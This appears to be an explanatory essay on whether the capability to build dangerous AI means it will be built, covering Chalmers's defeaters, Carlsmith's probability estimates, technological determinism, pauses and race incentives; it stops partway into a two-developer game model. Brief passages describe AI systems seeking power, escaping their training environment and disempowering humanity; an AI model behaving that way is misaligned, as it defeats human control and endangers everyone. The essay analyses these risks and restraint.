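# Does the ability to build dangerous AI mean that it will be built?

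## The difference between being able to build dangerous AI and building it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software and do part of the research used to build their successors. The companies and state projects that train the most capable systems are called frontier developers. Some researchers fear that this work will lead to dangerous AI, meaning AI capable enough to threaten all of humanity, whether by acting against human wishes or through misuse. Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task.

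Being able to build dangerous AI does not by itself imply that people will build it. Most households own matches and could burn down their own home tonight, but almost none will. Yet arguments for fearing dangerous AI often infer from humanity's ability to build AI it cannot control that it will sooner or later have to deal with such AI. To support that conclusion, they also need premises about what people want and what stands in their way. Technological determinism is one attempt to replace those premises with a general claim. It holds that physical constraints and competition determine which technologies people build, and that choice hardly matters. This view may be right, but it needs its own argument.

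### Five claims

At least five claims lie between "could" and a catastrophe:

- The laws of physics allow a system of the dangerous kind.
- Somebody has the means to build it, which include knowledge, computing power, money and staff.
- Somebody who has the means decides to build it.
- The attempt succeeds, and the system exists.
- Somebody uses the system, or loses hold of it, in a way that endangers humanity.

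The word "could" can mean that something is physically possible or that someone has the means to do it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, people who can plan ahead should be able to produce something comparable. But he also thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so in his view people did not yet have the means.

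Building an AI system is also different from using it. Development means training or otherwise making a system, even if nobody outside the developer ever uses it, and deployment means putting the finished system to use, inside the company or with the public. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, compares unsafe AI with unsafe aircraft. If engineers could not make planes that reliably stay in the air, people would not fly, and there would be few crashes. But a developer that trains a dangerous system and keeps it in the laboratory has still built it. Carlsmith also allows for "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of its training environment and gains influence that nobody meant to give it.

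Restraint means not building or using a technology that one could, or doing so later or more slowly than one could. It can be a pause, which halts some kind of development for a time, or a slowdown (also called pacing), which slows it. Restraint can also keep people from gaining the ability to build a technology in the first place, since somebody has to choose to pay for the research that makes it possible. Carlsmith expects humanity to reach the ability to create agents more capable than people "absent catastrophe, deliberate choice, or other disruption of scientific progress". An estimate of when the ability will arrive therefore depends partly on guesses about what people will choose.

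### Whose ability it is

A pianist who can play a sonata can choose whether to play it tonight. Chalmers states in a footnote that someone who has a capacity, enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances will exercise that capacity. The pianist's capacity and motivation belong to one person, but humanity is many people with no single will. Saying that "humanity can" do something may mean that a few people can do it, as with running a mile in under four minutes, or that it can be done only if a great many people and governments act together, as with cutting carbon emissions to nothing.

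One developer with the means and the wish to build dangerous AI is enough for it to be built, even if everyone else is reluctant. Preventing this requires every capable actor to refuse and to keep refusing.

As more actors become able to build dangerous AI, the chance that all of them refuse falls, even if each stays equally cautious. Suppose each actor has a 95% chance of refusing for good and decides independently. The chance that all refuse is about 77% (0.95^5) with five actors, 36% with twenty and 8% with fifty. Carlsmith expects the number of capable actors to keep growing once some can create advanced systems, unless someone works to prevent it. Carlsmith also expects these actors to differ in their beliefs, tolerance for risk and concern for others, so some plausibly will not be careful even if most are.

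That result depends heavily on the assumption that laboratories decide independently, however. They read the same research and may be subject to the same laws, so their decisions to refuse can be correlated. If the same evidence would persuade either all fifty or none, the chance that all refuse is close to the chance that any given one does. Capable actors can also stop each other. Chalmers considers the suggestion that a single machine more intelligent than humans would guarantee the outcome if it greatly valued making still better machines. He grants that this may be true if the machine is the first of its kind, but if others already exist, they may be able to control it and prevent that outcome. Similarly, one willing human builder is enough only if the unwilling cannot interfere. A joint refusal therefore depends on some power to enforce it and on verification, which lets each party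 check that the others are complying.

### What can stop someone who is able

Chalmers allows for the gap between ability and action by attaching the condition "absent defeaters" to each step of his main argument. By AI he means artificial intelligence at or above the level of an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that, absent defeaters, AI will arrive before long, AI+ will follow soon after AI, and AI++ will follow soon after AI+. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. The final step relies on the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine better than people at designing machines can design one better than itself.

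A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent beings, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create further intelligence. In the published paper, Chalmers does not count a failure of the capacity itself as a defeater. If each gain in intelligence yielded a smaller one in the next generation, 10% and then 5% and then 2.5%, progress would stall and his argument would be wrong. A reviewer on the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2009), who had heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, read the clause about defeaters more broadly, as "absent anything that may get in the way". That reading makes the conclusion nearly empty, since anything will happen unless something prevents it.

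Chalmers divides defeaters, the things that could stop people from building AI they are able to build, into two groups. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war that sets technology back or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters are people's unwillingness to continue and active prevention by legal, financial or military means. He admits that the line between a defeater and a lack of capacity is blurred, since a builder who runs out of resources might equally be said never to have had the capacity.

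The classification lists active prevention among the motives, which makes sense only if "we" are a single agent who has had second thoughts. But humanity has no single will. If a government cuts off the supply of chips to a laboratory that wants to press ahead, the laboratory faces worse circumstances but is as motivated as before.

Chalmers thought the most serious obstacles to superintelligence were those between being able to build it and building it. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, but he also thought it far from obvious that there would be any defeaters, and he doubted that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent such AI, because holding back would make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. The same reasoning drives a race, in which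 each developer speeds up or takes less care for fear of a rival. The West Point view is one group's opinion, reported in a footnote, but it shows how a shared wish to avoid something can fail to prevent it.

### The step from incentive to construction

Carlsmith's report assigns probabilities to a similar chain for what he calls APS systems. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or hacking. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do. Not every APS system would be dangerous, and Carlsmith says he has defined the category broadly. He gives a 65% probability that building such systems will be possible and affordable by 2070, and an 80% probability that, if so, there will be strong incentives to build them. The probability of both is 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%.

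None of the remaining four premises is that someone will build APS systems. The third is that safe APS systems will be much harder to make than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%). The fourth, which already refers to "deployed" systems, is that some of them will seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%). The last two are that this scales up to the disempowerment of nearly everyone (40%) and that such an outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%). The product of all six probabilities is about 5%, which Carlsmith had raised to more than 10% by May 2022.

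Carlsmith's premise about damage thus also covers the decision to build. His reasons for doubting that premise include that early accidents may alarm people into responding, and that developers have strong motives to avoid mistakes on such a scale. But he does not separate, within the remaining 35%, the chance that nobody builds or releases such systems from the chance that somebody releases them and they do limited harm. Elsewhere in the report he states his working assumption that "some of us—are going to barrel ahead anyway".

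Carlsmith's 80% for incentives does not show that people who can build dangerous AI will build it, either. His doubt is about whether such AI would be useful, since specialised tools that don't make their own plans might do the same work. An incentive, in his sense, can also exist for something nobody wants. If people will buy tables, and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though every buyer would prefer another kind. Even a strong incentive is only one factor in the decision to build. Profit, prestige, curiosity and fear of a competitor encourage people to go ahead, while liability, regulation and concern for their own families discourage them.

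Treating construction as a separate step adds two numbers to the calculation. Let *b* be the chance that somebody builds APS systems by 2070 if they are feasible and the incentives are strong, and *c* the chance if they are feasible but the incentives are weak. The second chance is above zero because, as Carlsmith notes, someone might build them out of scientific curiosity alone. The probability that they exist by 2070 is then 0.52*b* + 0.13*c*. With *b* at 90% and *c* at 20%, it is about 49%, only slightly below the 52% for feasibility and incentives alone. With *b* at 50% and *c* at 10%, it falls to 27%. These values for *b* and *c* are only illustrations, but they show that the disagreement is about whether restraint would work. Someone who thinks restraint is hopeless can accept 52% as approximately right, but that figure is much too high for someone who thinks restraint has an even chance.

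A fair objection to splitting arguments up like this is that people are reluctant to give any single premise a probability close to 100%, so each added premise tends to lower the total, whether or not it should. Carlsmith raises this problem himself, and replies that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go a certain way. Both points apply to the claim that people will build dangerous AI once they can. It should be a separate premise, and an honest estimate of its probability may be high.

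In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a book on superintelligence called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a conditional, so it could be true even if nobody ever builds superintelligence. It implies that everyone will die only when combined with a second claim, that someone will build it. For people who want humanity to survive, the conditional is a reason for nobody to build it, and therefore for the bans that some have proposed. The word "anyone" makes no exception for a careful builder or a friendly country, so according to the title a single builder of any kind would be enough.

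### "Ever" and "by a given date"

The claim that humanity will build dangerous AI can mean that it will do so by 2070 or that it will do so eventually. People who doubt the first claim often accept the second, because they think anything possible must happen if one waits long enough. Whether they are right depends on the yearly hazard, which is the chance that someone builds the technology in a given year if nobody has built it before.

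If the hazard is a constant 3% per year, the chance that nobody builds the technology is 0.97 in the first year, 0.97 × 0.97 over the first two years, and 0.97 to the fiftieth power, or about 22%, over 50 years. The chance that somebody has built it by then is therefore 78%, and it approaches 100% over time. If the hazard instead starts at 3% and halves every ten years, to 1.5% in the second decade, 0.75% in the third, and so on, the chance that somebody has built the technology climbs at first and then barely rises.

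| Years from the start | Built by then, hazard stays at 3% | Built by then, hazard halves every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 26% |
| 20 | 46% | 37% |
| 50 | 78% | 44% |
| 100 | 95% | 45% |
| No limit | 100% | 45% |

In the right-hand column, the chance that the technology is ever built stays below 50%, even though somebody might build it in any year. (If the hazard falls smoothly at the same rate instead of dropping at the end of each decade, the chance is lower still, at most about 36%.) The technology is certain to be built eventually only if the sum of the yearly hazards over all future years grows without limit, as it does with a constant 3%. If the hazard halves every decade, the sum is no more than 0.6, even after adding ten years at 3%, ten at 1.5% and all the decades after them.

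Even if somebody is certain to build dangerous AI eventually, it may take an extremely long time. For example, the chance that somebody builds it in a given year, if nobody has already, might be 3% in the first year, half of 3% in the second, a third of 3% in the third, and so on. Because these yearly chances add up without limit, somebody is certain to build it in the end, but the probability that it has been built reaches 50% only after several billion years.

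Whether the hazard for dangerous AI will rise or fall is an empirical matter. Cheaper computing and a growing number of able actors raise it. A working system of verification would lower it, and safer machines that do the same jobs might too. Chalmers doubts that prevention can succeed indefinitely, which amounts to a guess that the hazard will not keep falling. Even if the hazard stayed low for thirty years and then rose again, the low period would make a great difference to any claim about 2070 and to the people alive until then.

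### How near the ability may be

In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Recent estimates are far shorter. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At that milestone, an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

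The larger jump came on 10 November 2026 with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the same group's latest forecast. It draws on an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that the company Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. The group now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only even odds of this happening before 2029. The group gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which it calls TED-AI, will arrive before 2028.

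Others read the same evidence more cautiously. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured only the automation of AI research. People with longer timelines dispute that an automated researcher would quickly lead to expertise in every other field, for instance because data from those fields may be slow to collect, and METR's figures do not address that dispute. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Even with these doubts, the ability to build dangerous AI looks closer than it did in 2010. A sceptic about 2027 may still expect it within a few years, and so has reason to ask now whether anyone will use it.

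The forecast by Lifland and his colleagues assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", a narrower version of Chalmers's "absent defeaters" that excludes only one defeater. Several of their calculations extend a recent trend, which will continue only while people keep doing what produced it. The forecasters take this condition seriously, since in the same post they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their 2025 scenario already had two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", which start from roughly the same premises and differ because of what people decide once the ability is close.

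A panel of Swift Centre forecasters gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing, whether voluntary or imposed by government, will delay TED-AI by a year or more, Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* on the forum LessWrong. He estimates that adding the panel's expected delays to the AI Futures Project's forecast moves the median date back by seven to nine months. The panel was asked about delay, so its answers don't address whether TED-AI will ever be built. Its members' estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two ranged from 17% to 80%, largely because they disagreed about how fast China would catch up and whether it would agree to slow down too.

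## The argument that it will be built whatever anyone decides

Forecasts of deliberate pacing assume that people's decisions can affect when advanced AI arrives. Technological determinists think such decisions make little difference in the end. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), three founders of Mechanize, a company dedicated to automating the whole economy, argue for this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers "will only delay the inevitable". They think humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and the same way, whatever it chooses now.

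The three have a commercial interest in this conclusion, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. That is a reason to check the argument closely, but it doesn't make it wrong. They argue that AI able to replace human workers entirely is inevitable, which is a narrower subject than dangerous AI, and they expect such AI to do a great deal of good. But AI that could do every human job, including research and military planning, would have many of the abilities that people fear, so the argument is relevant here too.

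### Inventions that depend on earlier ones

The essay starts from the fact that inventions build on each other. People had to know how to grind lenses before they could invent the telescope, and how to generate electricity before they could invent electric lighting. Barnett and colleagues call this structure a tech tree, and say that people discover it rather than design it. They are right that it limits what anyone can build at a given time, but it doesn't mean that anyone has to build what becomes possible, just as knowing how to grind lenses didn't oblige anyone to make a telescope.

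The tree also doesn't fix the order of inventions that don't depend on each other. If five inventions are within reach and none needs the others, people can make them in 120 different orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a section-by-section reply to the essay, gives the example of computer security, where nothing in principle requires attack tools to come before defence tools. (Drago also has a commercial interest, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to keep people economically useful.) The order could matter a great deal for dangerous AI, since people might learn how to control such a system before or after they learn how to build it.

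### Several inventors at once

Barnett and colleagues support the step from "possible" to "inevitable" with examples of inventions that several people made independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found that they could produce aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passing a current through it. Neither knew of the other's work. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain the next month. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice of an almost identical design. Bell's filing was the fifth of the day, and Gray's was the thirty-ninth.

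The sociologist Robert K. Merton considered such multiple discoveries the normal pattern in science, and thought that discoveries made by only one person were the ones that needed explaining. The essay also gives GPT-4 as a recent example of how fast invention follows once the means exist. Judging by the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia, enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

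These cases do show that no single inventor was necessary. If Hall had given up chemistry, Héroult would still have given the world cheap aluminium. One AI developer dropping out may likewise change very little. But Hall and Héroult both wanted to make aluminium, Bell and Gray both wanted a patent, and nobody in these stories was trying to hold the invention back. The cases show that inventions come quickly when several capable people want them. A list of simultaneous inventions also can't include anything that everyone declined to invent, because nobody would have filed a patent for it.

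Suppose ten teams each have an independent 30% chance of making some invention within a decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97%, and the chance that two or more do is 85%, so simultaneous invention would be normal. If a law cut each team's chance to 1%, the chance that anyone succeeds would drop to about 10%. The frequency of simultaneous invention without the law is not evidence about whether a law could reduce the teams' chances that far. It does give some idea of how strict the law would have to be, since halving each team's chance to 15% would still leave an 80% chance that somebody succeeds.

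Drago adds that GPT-4 depended on unusual choices. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors who did not expect a return, and Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although keeping it private would have been more profitable. He concludes that such decisions brought general AI decades closer. That figure is a guess, because other companies might have done the same work a few years later. Still, the two years between the chips and the model are little evidence of how long it would have taken to build the model if nobody had wanted to spend the money.

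### Societies that developed apart

Nineteenth-century inventors could read the same scientific literature, so Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached the Americas in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farming, cities on rectangular grids, currency, dyed cotton, monumental stone buildings and the concept of zero. Both also had a monarch, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues suggest that these similarities arose because there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They compare them to the camera-like eyes that evolved independently in vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses.

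Drago answers this argument with the example of the wheel. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys, and the Maya built raised and paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but nobody there used carts, wagons or potter's wheels. A common explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull a cart. Drago objects that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs instead of using carts. He also mentions a Greek mechanical computer for astronomy from the second century BC, which nobody matched in complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD, and Roman concrete, which people forgot how to make for nearly two thousand years.

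*No True Scotland*, an essay on what such cases can teach, concedes that recent societies may be better evidence, but rejects leaving out surprising cases just because they are premodern or obscure. If these cases count, the record is mixed. Societies often converged on broad developments such as farming and states, but differed on particular machines, sometimes for a very long time.

A determinist can reply that carts weren't worth the trouble in Mesoamerica. That may be true, but it changes the theory to the claim that societies adopt a technology when its benefits to them outweigh its drawbacks. People can change that balance, for instance by making developers pay for the damage they do. The comparison with isolated societies also fits AI poorly. Each of those societies was a separate trial, so if one did without an invention, another could still make it. Today's AI developers are not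 isolated from one another, and one agreement could in principle cover them all.

### Bans and substitutes

Barnett and colleagues make a narrower claim about deliberate attempts to stop a technology. They accept that a ban can hold if a substitute works about as well and costs nearly the same. This is how they explain the tight regulation of nuclear power, since countries without it can use coal, gas or hydropower. But they think attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides. Their main example is nuclear weapons.

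According to this argument, Catholic monarchies in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries tried to limit the printing press through licensing and censorship, but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs to the rest of Europe and the United States, where new industries grew up. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, prosecuted developers and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have given the government a back door into encrypted messages. These efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

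In all three cases, the government wanted to control who had the technology and on what terms, not to keep everyone from having it. Licensing presses meant allowing some to run, Britain was keeping its machines for itself, and the Clipper Chip was itself an encryption device. We can therefore learn little from these cases about what happens if everyone able to build something agrees not to.

The technologies were also easy to copy. A smuggler can carry a drawing, and anyone can send software abroad. But training a frontier AI model takes large amounts of computing power from a specific supply chain. Carlsmith (2026) points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that this gives governments some leverage. (He now works at Anthropic but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.) He also warns that algorithms are harder to monitor than chips, and that as algorithms improve,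 developers can do more with any computing power that escapes control. The failure to contain encryption is therefore a better guide to whether governments can control algorithms than to whether they can control chips.

Drago considers the narrowed claim unfalsifiable, because a determinist can always say that a technology people did without wasn't decisive enough to count. This goes too far, because somebody could rate the advantages of many technologies without looking at what became of them, and then check whether people built the ones with the highest ratings. The essay doesn't do this. It concedes that human cloning looks like a genuine exception, then explains it by saying that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an edge. That may be true, but the theory can't predict anything unless somebody estimates the advantage before knowing the outcome.

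Whether a technology has a substitute can also depend on what people choose to develop. Drago notes that renewable energy could not compete with fossil fuels on price at first, but became competitive because governments and investors supported it while it lost money. If an advantage is irresistible only when nothing else offers it, one way to resist a dangerous technology is to fund a safer one that does the same job.

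### Why automation is a special case

Barnett and colleagues argue that AI has no such substitute and that, because machines could in principle do any task, a country that refused AI would fall far behind the rest. They use room cleaning to explain why AI that replaces people should outcompete AI that merely helps them. A cleaner with a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm still has to be in the room, but if a robot can clean by itself, a factory can make a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once.

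Drago hopes that AI that assists people can stay competitive. He suggests models that draw on one person's knowledge and work only for that person, and narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. In 2025 he could point to the clumsiness of autonomous agents as support, but that evidence is now out of date, and he admits that his alternatives are speculative. The essay makes the stronger argument about full automation.

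The argument is harder to extend to dangerous AI. A company buys a cleaning robot because the robot does what the company wants, and nobody benefits in that way from AI that they cannot control. Somebody might still build it if the useful system were also the dangerous one, if they didn't believe in the danger, or if the harm fell mostly on others. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett put the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within twenty years at about one in three, and he still co-founded Mechanize, which expects people to live on investments, welfare and charity instead. But a system that killed everyone would kill its builders too, so they have an incentive to build it only if they don't expect that to happen.

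### Competition without a decision

A more general argument for determinism does not rely on what builders want. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe, now at Google DeepMind, proposed a mechanism he called military–economic adaptationism. Societies adopt different technologies and institutions, some of which make them richer or stronger in war. Societies that have these conquer their neighbours, outcompete them, or frighten them into copying. Eventually, the societies that remain are those that adopted what works, even if nobody chose that result or would have wanted it. Dafoe still thinks choice can matter. He argues that accounts stressing technology and accounts stressing social choice can both be valid, depending mainly on the scale of analysis.

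This is a better explanation than the image of a stream, because it gives a reason why technology would advance whatever anyone decides. The process requires several competitors, no authority or agreement that binds them all, and a technology that helps those who adopt it before it harms them. Dangerous AI may not meet the last condition, because no society gains by building a system that destroys it along with everyone else. Even so, past competition may have left governments and companies with a habit of adopting whatever makes them stronger. That habit has served the survivors well, and it could lead them to build an AI that destroys them.

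The lack of any binding agreement need not be permanent either. Humanity coordinates badly at present, but it might improve, perhaps with AI tools made for the purpose, and a civilisation that could act on its intentions could choose which technologies to develop and in what order. However, institutions that take a century to build will be too late for a technology that may be only a few years away.

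### How belief in inevitability adds to the pressure

The AI race rests partly on a conviction that somebody will build transformative AI anyway. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this conviction to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer. In 1983 Vinge declared that a technological "singularity" was inevitable. The term means roughly a point at which accelerating progress transforms human life beyond recognition. In a paper for NASA ten years later, he gave competition as one of the causes, arguing that there was so much to gain from superintelligent machines that people would stop at nothing to be first.

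Fisher and Severini distinguish the strong view that such a transformation is certain from the weak view that it is likely. They argue that the strong view needs a great deal of support, and that believing it creates pressure to achieve the transformation first, which helps to bring it about.

The argument also affects lawmakers. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studies US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. At one, William Dally of Nvidia, which sells chips for AI, testified that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal said of calls for a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He was predicting what people like him would do, since a senator can propose a pause and vote for it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds a similar pattern in essays by the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, which make decisions by particular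 firms and investors look like the natural course of history. Yet Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the path to the "Intelligence Age" is "paved with compute, energy, and human will", and people can refuse to provide the last of these.

A belief can be convenient and still be true, and competitors would feel some pressure to build AI even if nobody had ever called it inevitable. But to the extent that this pressure comes from what each competitor expects the others to do, a credible agreement to stop would relieve it.

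### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) makes a more careful claim about the very long run, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. He conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

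Bostrom reasons that funding decisions can speed up or delay a capability, but that as instruments and knowledge improve, even a tiny effort may eventually be enough to achieve it. Suppose a project costs $10 billion today and the cost halves every two years. After twenty years it would cost about $10 million, which many organisations could afford. A ban that once had to restrain a few large companies would then have to restrain all of those organisations. This is a serious reason to expect a rising chance each year that someone builds dangerous AI, unless controls tighten as costs fall.

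But the conjecture applies only if research continues, and research could cease because of a catastrophe or because people decide to end it. The conjecture also includes no date. It is about capabilities, and different machines can provide the same one. If safe AI could cure the same diseases as dangerous AI, humanity could gain that ability without building the dangerous kind. Bostrom adds that having a capability does not imply that anyone will use it.

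He also describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop even with unlimited time. Or a technology might be feasible and the only way to gain some important capability, yet people might never develop it even though research continues. Determinists and their critics disagree about whether dangerous AI could be a case of the second kind, so citing the conjecture cannot settle the question.

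### What "only delay" concedes

Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to restrain a transformative technology by delaying it or regulating its use. This weakens their claim that technologies arrive in a more or less fixed order, because people who can delay one technology while they work on another can change which comes first. Carlsmith stresses that safety research takes time even if AI systems do most of it. If developers need two more years to make a system safe, a two-year delay could prevent a catastrophe without permanently stopping development.

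*Water Above the Ocean* is a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technodeterminist, who thinks that how a society produces things goes far towards determining what kind of society it is. The writer points out that much of the world's water has not reached the sea. Some lies in lakes high above sea level, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. The Amish still exist despite all the incentives of the modern world, but they are not an encouraging model for a whole country, because a state that uses modern weapons protects them. The essay also grants that in a feudal age, stronger neighbours would have conquered less efficient societies.

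Its other argument is that how an outcome comes about matters even if the outcome is inevitable. Britain was bound to lose its empire eventually, in the writer's view. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, but Indian independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. Delays can also last for many lifetimes. China kept silk-making secret from the West for centuries, although foreigners could have grown rich by learning it.

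Delay also has drawbacks. Barnett and colleagues think full automation would bring medical advances that extend billions of lives, and people who die before then would miss them. *Water Above the Ocean* similarly warns that holding back self-driving cars would lead to deaths. But these are reasons to hurry only if hurrying can bring the technology sooner. When the Mechanize founders ask engineers to help speed up the inevitable, they assume that people can change when it arrives. They are much less determinist about the timing than about what humanity will eventually build. While a delay lasts, nobody can tell whether it is temporary or a permanent refusal.

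### Whether a pause might never end

Some people oppose a pause for the opposite reason, that it might last forever. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, posted on LessWrong on 30 November, wolajacy (2026) argued that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. The post reverses Yudkowsky and Soares's title to "if no one builds it, everyone dies".

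wolajacy attributes AI progress to two forces. One is Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, and the other is the growth of investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. The post cites the recent crisis over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as an example of how easily markets take fright. A pause would break the momentum, and investors would be slow to return. The likely result is an AI winter, a period when funding and interest dry up, with only Moore's law left to drive progress.

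Earlier the same month, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) had written in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the risk of an extremely long stop was low. She argued that if AI is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it. She compared worrying about such a stop to being on fire and not wanting anyone to put out the flames, in case you can never get warm again.

Even if investment collapsed, Moore's law alone might bring AI back within a few decades. Suppose the cost of computing halves every two years and spending on the largest training run doubles every year. The computing power used in that run then grows a thousandfold in under seven years. If spending stops growing, the same increase takes about twenty years. If spending first falls to a tenth of its former level and stays there, it takes nearly twenty-seven. Better algorithms would shorten the wait. These rates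 are only illustrative, but they suggest that losing investors would postpone superintelligence by decades at most. A permanent stop would need something that keeps working as computing gets cheaper, such as laws that stay in force, as the bans on human cloning have so far.

Anyone who fears that a pause would be permanent can't also claim that superintelligence is inevitable. If frightened investors could delay it for twenty years, then its arrival depends on people continuing to pay for it, and it might never be built. The objections that a pause would be futile and that it might never end can both be right only if they concern different kinds of pause. A halt in one country might just let another take the lead, while a halt everywhere might be hard to end. Much depends on whether rivals would stop together.

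## Why rivals may build what each of them fears: a model of the race

Rivals will stop together only if each prefers a joint halt to carrying on and trusts the others to keep to it. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). Their companies are still competing to build more capable systems. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers an explanation that doesn't assume anyone is lying or foolish.

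### What a developer gains by carrying on

The most obvious incentive is money. On 18 November 2026, Anthropic priced its first public sale of shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The sale and a private placement together raised about $119.5 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*). In September, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). By early November, it had reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

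Revenue is much smaller than these valuations, though it is growing fast. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the same quarter, according to its president, Greg Brockman (Blake 2026, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*). Investors who pay such prices are betting on better future models.

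Anthropic acknowledges this in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders. The company says that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier AI, and that its models' capabilities may then advance faster than its safety measures, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. It has also committed about $750 billion to computing. Some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their use fairly quickly. Stopping would therefore be very expensive for the company.

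In the same prospectus, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so the warning alone is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

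Other incentives have less to do with revenue. A developer that falls behind may lose researchers who want to work on the best models. Governments care about prestige, and Basu describes President Trump as treating American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. A developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals may think everyone is safer if it wins, much as scientists in the Second World War feared leaving the atomic bomb to Germany. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

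### A game with two builders

Suppose two developers each choose whether to build a dangerous system or hold back. Winning alone is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. If both hold back, they stay level, which is also worth 0.5. A catastrophe is worth −10 to each. For now, suppose the risk of catastrophe is *p* whether one or both build.

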